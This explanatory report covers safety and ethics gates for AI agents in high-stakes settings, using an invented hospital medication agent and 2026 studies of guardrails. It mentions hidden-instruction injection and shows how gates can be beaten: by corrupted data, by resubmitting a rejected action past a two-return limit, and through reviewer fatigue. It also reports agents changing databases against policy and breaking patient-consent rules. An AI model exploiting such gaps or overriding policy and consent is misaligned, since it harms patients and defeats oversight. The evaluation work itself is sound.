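# Safety and ethics gates for AI agents in high-stakes domains, and re-testing after capability upgrades

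## Basic terms and a hospital example

A safety or ethics gate for an AI agent is a control that blocks an action, such as a payment or a prescription, or a whole new version of the agent, unless it meets a stated standard. Organisations have most reason to use gates where an agent's mistake could injure people, lose them money or cut off their electricity. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, connect new tools or relax a limit, and after each change somebody has to decide how much the earlier test results still count. Re-testing means running new tests before the changed agent is allowed to keep the previous version's powers.

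An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or a person has to step in. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious instructions hidden in a document may lead a chatbot to produce misleading text, but can lead an agent with tools to run unauthorised code or leak data. Because an agent works in a loop, a small error early in a run can also lead to a serious action several steps later.

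The harness is everything around the model: prompts, rules, memory, tools and control code. Definitions vary. Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, includes memory, permissions and the handling of tool calls, but excludes the files and databases the agent acts on. We use a broad definition here because a change outside the model can affect what an agent achieves as much as a new model does. Liu cites an early demonstration with GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when developers placed it in an iterative loop, which was higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in a single attempt.

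### The hospital agent

An invented hospital runs a medication agent on four wards. The agent reads patient records and drafts about 300 medication orders a day. Where it has permission, it also places the order, and the pharmacy dispenses the drug without anyone retyping it. On its own, the agent may place only repeat orders for 40 common drugs. A doctor or pharmacist has to sign any other order. All numbers about this hospital, here and later, are illustrative.

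The model comes from an outside developer. Hospital staff maintain most of the harness, which includes the prompt describing the job, the prescribing rules, the link to the records system, the ordering tool and the notes the agent keeps from one shift to the next.

Suppose the agent orders the next due dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, the hospital's software runs several checks on it. A check is a single test with a stated standard, such as a daily dose below the maximum for this patient's kidney function. This is a safety check because it tests for a risk of harm beyond a set limit. The software also checks whether the patient has refused the drug and whether the agent has the authority to order it. These are ethics checks, which cover consent, fairness, honesty and the limits of the agent's authority. The action gate then uses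 the results to allow the order, block it, return it for correction or escalate it to a person.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing ("evals" are evaluations), distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. By the same reasoning, the hospital's dose check has to read the order that the pharmacy would receive, because the agent's summary of it could be wrong.

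Some months later the developer releases a stronger model. The hospital installs it and, in the same week, connects a tool that reads prescriptions from outside pharmacies. Both changes are capability upgrades, meaning changes to the model, harness, tools or computing budget that may expand what the agent can do. A change counts as an upgrade even if nobody has proved that the agent's abilities have grown.

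The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent chooses its own steps, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. The pharmacy tool expands the hospital agent's action-space. The new model doesn't change the action-space, but the agent may now use the same tools more skilfully, or in combinations that nobody saw from the old version.

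The hospital keeps a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that staff run on each version to find failures the earlier version did not have. The set holds 500 past orders, and the new version passes all of them. The rest of the subject concerns decisions such as whether the new version may go on placing orders for the 40 drugs that same evening or must be re-tested first.

### May this action go ahead, and may this version be in use?

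The action gate deals with one order at a time, so it cannot determine whether a given version may be used at all, or with which permissions. The release gate determines that. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Governed Capability Evolution*, which covers robots whose skills come as replaceable software modules. They tried their scheme on simulated robots. In their account, ordinary runtime control determines whether a proposed use of a skill may execute now, while admission determines whether a new version of the skill may become part of what the robot can execute.

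They write the admission decision as a function, which in words comes to this:

*U*(candidate version, current version, runtime policies, context) → {reject, sandbox, shadow, activate, rollback-review}

A candidate in the sandbox may run only in isolation. In shadow mode, it runs beside the current version without controlling anything. At the hospital, the new version would draft orders for real patients, but no pharmacy would receive them. "Activate" puts the candidate into use under monitoring. "Rollback-review" also puts it into use, but tentatively, with the old version ready to be restored or a supervisor reviewing the change.

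Because the current version is among the inputs, the decision involves comparing the candidate with it as well as checking the candidate against a pass mark. The decision also depends on context. Qin and colleagues note that the same candidate may be admissible in a simulation but not in a space shared with people. Similarly, a hospital could admit a version for drafting orders in an outpatient clinic but refuse it on the intensive care ward.

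The hospital example differs from the formal model of Qin and colleagues, in which the robot's central decision-making stays fixed and only the skill modules change. The hospital has replaced the model that proposes every action, which is a larger change than any the formal model describes. The distinction between admitting an action and admitting a version still applies, but the comparison of one module with its successor is harder to apply to the hospital.

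Either gate can work properly while the other fails. The new version might draft doses that are a little too high for elderly patients but always under the permitted maximum. Every order would then pass the dose check, even though the hospital should not be using that version. A version that is fit for use may also propose a dangerous order because someone typed a patient's weight wrongly, and then only the action gate can stop the order.

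The gates also depend on each other. If the hospital approves the new version only for drafting, the action gate must send every order to a doctor or pharmacist, including the correct ones. Anthropic lets users of its own products set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The action gate applies such settings, but choosing them for a new version is a release decision. Qi and colleagues use similar terms, with "permission gates" for an agent's actions and "release gating" for decisions about deployment.

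### What makes a domain high-stakes

Gates require time and staff, and most agent actions do not justify much of either. A high-stakes domain is a setting where a wrong action can cause severe or irreversible harm, often to people who did not choose the risk. Applying this definition requires knowing how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people are exposed, and whether they accepted the risk.

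IMDA's guidance covers part of this. Its factors for how severe an agent's failures could be include the domain's tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, and the scope and reversibility of its actions. An agent that schedules a meeting wrongly can reschedule it, whereas an email to someone outside the organisation is hard to take back. The guidance also describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles password resets without an engineer but does not handle security changes. IMDA's list, which is explicitly not exhaustive, has no separate entry for the number of people exposed or their acceptance of the risk, both of which belong in the definition.

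The drug order is a high-stakes action by any reading. A wrong dose can kill. Staff can cancel the order until a nurse gives the drug, but after that they can only treat the effects, so the error is reversible only if someone notices it in time. One order puts one patient at risk, but a fault in that version of the agent puts every patient with the same condition at risk. The patient's consent to treatment is also not consent to be among the first people exposed to errors in new software.

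A mistake can be irreversible without being high-stakes. If an agent books a restaurant for the wrong evening and the restaurant is full on the right one, the dinner can't be recovered, but the loss is small and falls mostly on the person who asked for the booking. The definition therefore has to mean significant irreversible harm, because otherwise sending any email would count as high-stakes.

A bulk mailing is the harder case. Suppose an agent sends a patient a message asking them to ring the hospital switchboard and confirm their address. One such message does no harm, but a million in a morning would jam the line for people calling about an emergency, who had no part in the arrangement and never accepted its risks. A gate that examined each message alone would pass them all. IMDA lists a similar danger, overwhelming outside systems with requests, among the harms agents can cause.

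The stakes therefore depend on the combined effect of all the actions a permission allows, not on any single action. The mailing agent is a low-stakes system with a cap of fifty messages a day (again an illustrative figure), but it becomes a high-stakes one if someone raises the cap far enough, even without changing the model.

Unlike the other factors, acceptance does not affect whether an activity is high-stakes. Surgery remains high-stakes even when the patient has consented to its grave risk. Consent does change how much the people running the system owe to those who bear the risk, and people who never had a choice have a stronger claim to see evidence first.

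### The rule and its origins

Under the rule examined here, if an AI agent's capability has changed in a high-stakes setting, passing the existing checks is not enough for it to keep its old permissions. In the hospital example, the new version's perfect score on 500 cases counts in its favour, but it cannot place orders until it has been re-tested.

The rule rests on a narrow claim, that the old results no longer support the permission by themselves, chiefly because staff chose the test cases with the old version's abilities in mind. The new version may well prescribe better than the old one, and if so, every week of delay leaves patients with worse prescribing. That is a serious reason not to apply the rule too widely. Developers ordinarily favour speed. In Anthropic's guide to testing, one advantage of a good test suite is that a team can assess a new model, tune its prompts and upgrade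 in days, while competitors without one face weeks of testing. That seems right for a restaurant-booking agent, but it is much less clear whether the same tests would be enough for an agent that orders drugs.

Re-testing AI agents after an upgrade draws on several older practices. Software engineers re-run fixed tests after a change to catch whatever it broke. Anthropic's guide applies this to agents, saying that a regression suite should have a pass rate near 100% and that tasks that once measured a new ability can later join it. Engineers also learned to release in stages, for instance by sending a small fraction of traffic to the new version while the old one keeps running. Qin and colleagues cite research that found breaking changes in about a third of software-library releases despite their version labels, which is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's word that an update is minor.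 Safety engineering contributed change control, in which a proposed modification to a plant or procedure is reviewed against the original safety analysis before anyone makes it. In May 2026, IMDA added change-management recommendations to its guidance, intended to keep small changes from having outsized effects. The most recent practice comes from AI developers. Since 2023, some have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stricter safeguards. While regression testing looks for things that have stopped working, a capability threshold gives a reason to test, and perhaps restrict, a system in which everything works better than before.

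## How an action gate decides

A gate controls an agent only if the agent has no other way to act. At the invented hospital, the agent has no login for the pharmacy's system. When it calls its ordering tool, the software behind the tool holds the proposed order and sends it to the pharmacy only after the gate releases it, a step called interception. The gate can't detect an order that bypasses it, for example because someone connected a second ordering tool and forgot to route it through the gate.

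Most of an agent's tool calls only look something up, and checking all of them would slow the agent down. JevAct, the gate described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), mainly intercepts calls that change a record and messages in which the agent gives up and hands the user to a person. A lookup can also do harm if it exposes private data, so the hospital would have to decide which lookups to check.

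Suppose the agent proposes 1 gram of an antibiotic every 12 hours for the patient with failing kidneys, and the gate has intercepted the order. (The doses here are illustrative.)

### Reading the current state

Besides the order, the gate needs the patient's latest kidney test, weight, allergies and other drugs to check whether the dose is safe, and any note that the patient has refused treatment. It fetches these from the hospital's records, not from the agent's summary.

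This step can reveal that the order conflicts with the record, but not that the record itself is wrong. If a laboratory filed another patient's kidney result under this patient's name, the order will match the record. Missing or outdated information is easier to catch. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security company's specification for gates on high-risk actions, labels each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Only valid evidence counts towards allowing the action, so a kidney test that is too old has the same effect as no test.

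A gate that reads only part of the record can itself cause harm. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a public set of tasks. In each task, an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy and can change a database. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In many of the tasks, the policy requires the agent to refuse. Im counted a premature commitment whenever the agent changed the database in a task that called for no change, such as by cancelling a flight booking when the policy did not allow it. Without gates, this happened in 60 of 540 conversations, 58 on airline tasks and 2 on retail tasks.

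Im then ran the same tasks with three gates of increasing strictness. In the mildest, GPT-4.1 mini checked the evidence before each database change, but the change went ahead even if the check failed. A stricter gate returned the failed draft to the agent for up to two corrections and then let the last draft through. If a draft still failed, the strictest gate blocked it and ended the conversation. Compared with no gate, the strictest gate did not significantly reduce premature commitments for either model in either domain. The most hopeful result came from GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, where 11 matched runs had a premature commitment only without the gate and 4 had one only with it, but chance could explain this difference. In retail, where there were almost no premature commitments to prevent, the gate may have made GPT-4.1 worse. It turned 17 correct decisions about whether to change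 the database into wrong ones and corrected only 4, although this difference was also not significant after Im adjusted for the number of comparisons.

One possible cause, seen in the logs of two retail conversations, is that the checking model received only a digest of each conversation. The digest contained the last 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters, and shrank to 8 messages if it grew too long. In one conversation, the agent drafted a legitimate change to an order, but the order's status was at character 950 of a database reply and had been cut. The checking model rejected the draft five times, mostly because nothing confirmed the status, and the gate ended the conversation. In the other, the checking model rejected legitimate requests because the digest had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Im did not rerun the experiment with a repaired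 digest, so nobody knows how much of the overall result this fault explains. In a hospital, a gate with the same fault would miss a kidney result on the second page of a long record because it read only the first.

### Fixed rules

Next, the gate applies rules written in ordinary code. The proposed order comes to 2 grams a day. The hospital's dosing table allows 1 gram a day at this level of kidney function, so the order fails. Such a rule gives the same result every time, runs almost instantly and is short enough for a pharmacist to read and correct.

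The order in which a gate applies its rules matters. In a common arrangement described by Huang and Zhou (2026) in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else. Rules that approve low-risk actions come next, and whatever remains goes to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. In the hospital's gate, however, a model examines the remaining orders before a person does.

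Fixed rules are good at arithmetic, dates, limits and permissions, and JevAct offers some evidence of how much they contribute. Before the agent starts work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into yes-or-no questions about the conversation, which another model answers, and code that computes facts from the database. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57% with only the questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. The code seemed to provide most of the benefit, though with only 50 tasks run once each, a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

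Code can also contain mistakes. The first version of JevAct's code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct database changes on airline tasks kept aside for testing, and one round of repairs cut this to 1.4%. If the code crashes, JevAct treats the result as "no violation found". That may be acceptable for a flight booking, but a crashed dose check should stop a drug order, because nobody knows whether the dose is safe.

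A rule can catch only mistakes that its writers foresaw. For example, an order for a permitted dose of a permitted drug may pass every rule in the dosing table even if it is for the wrong patient.

### A model's judgement

A gate can't answer every question by looking it up in a database. For example, a nurse may have written that the patient was sick after the last dose and "doesn't want that one again". A rule can't reliably tell whether the patient is refusing treatment or asking for an alternative, so the hospital's gate asks a second AI model, separate from the agent.

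JevAct uses a model called Kev for this purpose. Kev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The gate counts an answer as "no" only when Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so in cases of doubt the action passes. *Think Before You Act* reports a test of the questions, separate from the code, on 260 airline database changes already labelled correct or incorrect. Kev caught 32 of the 101 incorrect changes and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones.

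Of the 101 incorrect changes, 42 would have passed even if the judging model had answered every compiled question correctly, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what each customer had asked for. An agent can follow the whole policy and still move someone to the wrong flight. The hospital's gate therefore has to compare the order with the doctor's treatment plan as well as with the prescribing rules.

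A judging model can also miss a hazard that is visible on the screen. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well four guardrails (models set up to judge an agent's next action) could classify 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best one, based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the human labels 79.9% of the time. It made no mistakes on 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but was right only half the time on 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had added a hazard to the computer's files or settings. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep.

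Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran 45 of these hazardous tasks from start to finish. The agent completed 37.8% of them unsafely without a guardrail and 33.3% with the best one, a difference of two tasks. The share completed safely stayed at 62.2%, because the guardrail made one unsafe run safe but wrongly halted a run that would have been safe. All the guardrails used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that a guardrail that scores well on single actions may give very little protection over a whole task.

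### Allow, block, return or escalate

The antibiotic order has failed the dose rule, but the agent can easily fix it, so the gate returns the order with the reason. The agent then proposes 1 gram once a day, and the gate checks the new order from the beginning, since a correction can introduce a new error. The gate would have blocked the order if no revision could help, for instance because the patient was severely allergic to the drug. It would have escalated the order to a doctor or pharmacist if the kidney test were missing or the model's answer uncertain. An order that passes every check goes through without anyone's signature, provided this version of the agent has permission to place it.

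Returning an action can make an agent more successful as well as safer. JevAct's largest gains came on the 114 Telecom tasks of tau2-bench, in which the agent helps a simulated customer repair a phone connection. Agents often gave up too early on these tasks. When an agent tried to transfer the customer to a person, JevAct checked which repair steps the agent had not yet tried and returned the list. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without the gate, from 74.6% to 82.5%.

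GPT-4.1 played the customer in those tests. When gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, played the customer instead, the gain did not appear. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts changed by −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4. The Telecom result is therefore weak evidence of how the gate would perform with real customers, and even weaker evidence of how it would perform in a hospital.

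It is also hard to tell how much of a gain comes from accurate checking and how much from giving the agent a second try. *Think Before You Act* tested this on the airline tasks by returning every database change once without checking it. GPT-4.1's success rate stayed at 50%, but with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 32% to 42%, as much as with the real gate. Tests of a gate should include this comparison, because a gate that helps only by prompting a second look will not stop an error the agent repeats.

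The gate also needs a rule for an agent that keeps failing. JevAct returns a database change at most twice, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop, which makes sense when the aim is to finish customer-service tasks. In the hospital, an agent could get a forbidden dose past such a gate by submitting it three times. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan stop the run after three rejected proposals, which is safer. The hospital's gate sends the order to a pharmacist after the second rejection.

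### The last check before the drug leaves

An hour may pass before the pharmacy prepares the antibiotic. In that time, a new kidney result can arrive, a doctor can stop the treatment, or a software fault can alter the order. The earlier approval may no longer apply to the order the pharmacy is about to fill.

In Wu and colleagues' scheme, approval can lead to a grant, a single-use permission tied to the exact action that the gate examined. The system that carries out the action must redeem the grant, and when it does, it checks again that the action and the conditions have not changed. For the antibiotic, a changed dose or an expired kidney test would invalidate the grant. Wu and colleagues built a small test version for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. This is evidence that a duplicated message would not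 pay someone twice, but it does not show that the scheme works in a real bank or hospital. They also state that the scheme can't establish whether the evidence is true or whether the action is what the person wanted.

A late check is useful for robots because their surroundings can change after a gate approves a movement. LEASH, a set of gates for robot arms (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reviews the task, then each proposed movement, and finally any operation that is hard to reverse, such as opening the gripper or pouring a drink. In one test, the arm has to put a dumbbell into a laundry basket, but a cat jumps into the basket while the arm is lifting the dumbbell. The movement was safe when the gate approved it, so only a new camera image can reveal that letting go has become dangerous.

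Late checks have to be fast. In early trials, Zhu and colleagues found that a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check. Each task required ten or more checks, so they switched to faster models that return only a score. A final check on a drug order is mostly database lookups and could take a fraction of a second. It can't detect later errors, such as a nurse giving the drug to the wrong patient.

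### Missed violations and false blocks

A gate can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is a wrong action that the gate lets through. A false block is a good action that it stops, whether by blocking, returning or escalating it.

Suppose the hospital extends the agent from four wards to the whole building, where it proposes 1,000 orders a day, of which 10 are wrong. The gate misses 10% of wrong orders and stops 2% of good ones. (All these figures are illustrative.)

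- Wrong orders let through: 10 × 0.10 = 1 a day
- Wrong orders stopped: 10 − 1 = 9 a day
- Good orders stopped: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8, or about 20 a day

The gate therefore stops about 29 orders a day, and roughly two-thirds of those stops are mistakes. This happens even though it lets through 98% of good orders, because there are 99 good orders for every wrong one.

The same arithmetic shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a gate. This gate decides about 979 of 1,000 orders correctly (97.9%). A gate that allowed everything would decide 990 correctly (99%) but let all 10 wrong orders through. To judge a gate, a hospital needs both error rates and the number of wrong orders the agent proposes, all of which can change when the agent changes.

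Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other. Besides testing gates, Im asked several models to grade finished conversations that two people had already labelled. Without the company's policy, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of 11 conversations containing a forbidden change and failed 11 of 55 that were correct in every respect. With the policy in its instructions, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. The table applies these rates, and those of Kev's questions in JevAct, to the hospital's 1,000 orders.

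| Check | Wrong cases missed | Good cases stopped | Wrong orders let through per day | Good orders stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital gate (illustrative) | 10% | 2% | 1 | 20 |
| Kev's questions alone, *Think Before You Act* | 69 of 101 | 2 of 159 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, Im | 6 of 11 | 11 of 55 | 5 | 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy, Im | 0 of 11 | 40 of 55 | 0 | 720 |

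These figures are not forecasts, because the samples are small, the cases come from customer service, and Im's models graded whole conversations after the fact. But the last row shows why catching every violation isn't enough to recommend a check. If a gate stopped 720 good orders a day, the pharmacists would have to redo the agent's work, and they would probably switch the gate off.

False blocks can also cause harm. Most take a pharmacist only a few minutes to resolve, but a patient with a severe infection can die while an antibiotic order waits in a queue. The hospital may therefore accept more false blocks for repeat orders not due until the evening than for urgent first doses.

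### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

Adding a second check can reduce missed violations. If each check misses 10% of wrong orders and their errors are independent, both will miss the same order 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). With 10 wrong orders a day, an average of one would get through every ten days instead of one every day.

That calculation assumes that the second check is as likely to catch an order the first one missed as any other wrong order. In general, the probability that both miss is

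*P*(both miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose both checks use the patient's weight, and someone typed 80 kilograms instead of 50. If one check passes an overdose for that reason, the other will too. If half of the first check's misses come from faults like this, the second check will miss at least half of them, and the combined miss rate will be at least 5% instead of 1%. If both checks fail on exactly the same orders, the second adds nothing.

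*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a simulation of a local power network with 26 solar installations. An agent may ask to let some installations send more power into the network, which raises the voltage, and the gate calculates whether the voltage would exceed a safe limit. The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the network's current state. In one part of the test, the gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests if the data had been sound. When Xia corrupted the data from the solar installations, the gate's calculation still worked but started from a false estimate, and the gate approved 95% of those requests.

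Xia then gave the gate up to four readings from customers' electricity meters, which the corruption had not affected, and had it try out part of the change before approving the rest. Unsafe approvals fell to 3.1%. Stricter standards helped much less without the new evidence. A gate with a safety margin of 1% still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. Querying the corrupted source again left unsafe approvals at 94%.

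With sound data, the gate using independent evidence rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the original gate. All of Xia's safe requests were within 1% of the voltage limit, where small meter errors matter most, so the increase would be smaller in ordinary operation. Even so, adding a check that can stop an action usually adds false blocks. Two independent hospital checks that each stop 2% of good orders would together stop about 39 a day, compared with 20 for one check.

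Checks may be independent with respect to one fault but not another. Electricity reaches the network on three wires, called phases, and a register lists which phase each installation and meter is on. A wrong entry caused errors in both the gate's model of the network and its reading of the meters. In these cases, the original gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the improved one still approved 12%.

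Xia also gave the improved gate as a tool to two agents, built on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the voluntary version, the agents could choose whether to use the gate. In the compulsory version, the grid carried out only actions the gate had approved. Haiku used the gate in 93% of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe cases, Haiku caused 10 violations when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet caused 11 and 14. The gate had approved the action in all but one of these 47 violations, and the remaining one came from the gate's own trial step. Most of the violations occurred in the runs with wrong phase entries.

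A compulsory gate still protects against an agent that doesn't check. Xia also ran a simple program that never consulted the checker. It caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, because the grid then carried out none of the program's requests. Once an agent does check, the remaining risk is mostly that the checker is wrong, and only better evidence or a different kind of check will reduce that risk.

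Models can share blind spots as well as data. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently to do the same job failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the tests by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, the agent and the best guardrail came from different companies, yet the guardrail let through most of the unsafe runs. Both models may have overlooked the same hazards, or the guardrail may simply have been weak. LEASH gives the robot's planner and all three of its gates the same written safety policy. This provides the planner with the rules it has to follow, but all four may miss a hazard that the policy omits.

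The hospital would therefore gain more from a check that reads the patient's weight from the bed scale than from a second model reading the same record. It could also have both a fixed rule and a model check the same order, since the rule's arithmetic and the model's reading of a note tend to fail for different reasons.

### Human approval is also a check

Escalation ends with a doctor or pharmacist, but people also miss wrong orders and refuse good ones. Im's two human reviewers saw the full policy and the whole conversation, but not the automatic graders' decisions. They agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 65% of 120 conversations, and in 74% after meeting to settle their criteria. They agreed on whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone in 75%, so at least one of them must have been wrong in the other 25%.

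Reviewers in a working hospital have less time and many more cases. Huang and Zhou warn of approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex. They do not measure how often this happens, and the rate probably depends on the job, the screen and the number of requests. There is reason to expect it here, because a pharmacist who reviews the gate's 29 stopped orders each day will find that about 20 were fine and will learn that approving is usually right.

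Approving orders out of habit can undo much of what the gate achieves. Suppose the pharmacist approves half of the stopped orders without reading them and judges the others perfectly (again an illustrative assumption). Of the 9 wrong orders the gate caught, 4 or 5 will then go through, so with the 1 it missed, 5 or 6 will reach patients each day. A better gate would barely help unless it also reduced the number of false blocks. This is one reason to let low-risk orders through automatically. Huang and Zhou note that this is difficult because the gate stops safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and maintaining the categories becomes a burden if they are too fine.

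A human reviewer can also end up relying on the same evidence as the agent. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, "dose adjusted for kidney function", the pharmacist cannot see that the agent misread the test. The screen should show the test result, its date, the permitted dose and the reason the gate stopped the order.

The hospital could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by placing invented orders with known errors in the approval queue, set so that the pharmacy can never fill them, and counting how many the reviewers approve. Adding some correct invented orders would show how often they refuse good ones. The staff should know that these tests happen, but not which orders are invented. If reviewers approve 3 of 10 wrong orders on a quiet morning and 6 of 10 at the end of a night shift, the hospital can use those error rates to decide how many orders it is reasonable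 to send them.

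## What safety checks and ethics checks each ask

A reviewer who wrongly approves a medical order may have missed a dangerous dose or a patient's refusal, and a check that reliably catches one of these may never catch the other.

A safety check estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mild rash may be acceptable for a drug the patient needs, but the same chance of death from a sleeping tablet is not. An ethics check assesses whether the action is permissible, and a low risk is not enough to make it so. A hospital, for example, has to respect a patient's refusal of a drug even if the drug would only do her good.

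Researchers separate safety from ethics in different ways. Medical ethicists often use four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Because avoiding harm is one of the four, tests of medical ethics usually include some questions about safety. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (Jin, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its safety questions cover emergency care and drug use, including dosage limits and interactions. Its ethics questions cover laws and professional rules in 12 areas, such as organ transplantation.

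### Four drug orders

Suppose the hospital's agent drafts four orders, all within its authority to draft.

| Order | Safety check | Ethics check |
|---|---|---|
| The next dose of a blood-pressure tablet that the patient has agreed to take | Pass | Pass |
| A correct dose of a sleeping tablet for a patient who told the nurse she doesn't want it | Pass | Fail |
| More morphine for a patient who has asked for it, although his lung disease means the dose could stop his breathing | Fail | Pass |
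| Twice the safe dose of a sedative for a patient who has refused it | Fail | Fail |

The sleeping tablet and the morphine need different remedies. No change of dose makes the sleeping tablet acceptable, so somebody has to talk to the patient. The morphine patient has already made his wishes clear, and asking him again won't make the dose safer, so a doctor has to find another way to treat his pain. The gate should report which check failed, because the agent and the pharmacist can't work out what to do next from "order rejected" alone.

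### Making an ethics check testable

The hospital needs a written standard that two people could apply to the same record and get the same result. "Does this order respect the patient?" is too vague for that. For consent, the standard might be that the patient has agreed to this drug, or to a treatment plan that includes it, and has not refused it since.

It helps to list what doesn't count as consent. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated healthcare workflows for agents, does this for calls inviting patients to enrol in a care programme. If a patient agrees to talk about sleep, the agent may not treat this as agreement to enrol. Even after the patient agrees to enrol, the agent has to ask permission again before asking about trauma or suicidal thoughts.

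*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for companies that build medical AI. The company first sets acceptance criteria, such as 95% accuracy in identifying a condition and consistent performance across patient groups. It adds fairness metrics, which compare errors between groups, and transparency metrics, which measure whether users can understand a prediction. Nemteanu and colleagues want clinicians and patients, not only engineers, to help choose the criteria, because how much error is acceptable is partly a moral question. The company applies the same metrics again after any change to the model, however small. Nemteanu and colleagues planned a pilot but reported no results from it, so we don't yet know whether SAFE-AI catches problems that companies would otherwise miss.

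Once the hospital has a standard, qualified people label a set of cases, and the hospital measures how far they agree. The simple percentage can mislead. If two reviewers each pass 90% of cases at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such reviewers who agree on 90% of cases have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A low kappa can mean that the standard is vague or that the reviewers disagree about the ethics. Rewriting the standard may fix the vagueness, but it won't resolve the disagreement.

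The hospital then has to measure the check's errors separately for each group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients refuse a drug, and 100 of them speak through an interpreter. The check misses 5% of refusals by the other 900 and 20% of refusals by these 100. It misses 65 refusals in all, or 6.5%, which gives no hint that one group fares four times worse. (These figures are illustrative.)

Staff can test the agent for unfairness by changing only the patient's race or gender in a case and checking whether the decision changes. *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B model changed its decision 2.6% of the time for race and 2.2% for gender.

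An action gate that checks one order at a time can't compare how similar patients are treated. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) examined groups of AI agents that discuss a patient and agree on how urgently the patient needs care. In one case, the agents assessed two versions of the same patient, one Black and one White. Both answers looked defensible, but they differed by one level of urgency. A reviewer who saw only one of the records could have approved it without noticing a problem. The action gate can check consent and authority for each order, but most fairness tests need many cases and so belong in the release gate.

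### How well models apply the standards

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests whether agents follow ethical and procedural rules while they work. It simulates 47 real cases of patients who needed help getting care, in which an agent deals with insurers, clinics and pharmacies. Software checks each action as the agent takes it, including whether the agent has the necessary permission. Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs.

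The agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of its runs. Patient consent accounted for 82% of permission failures.

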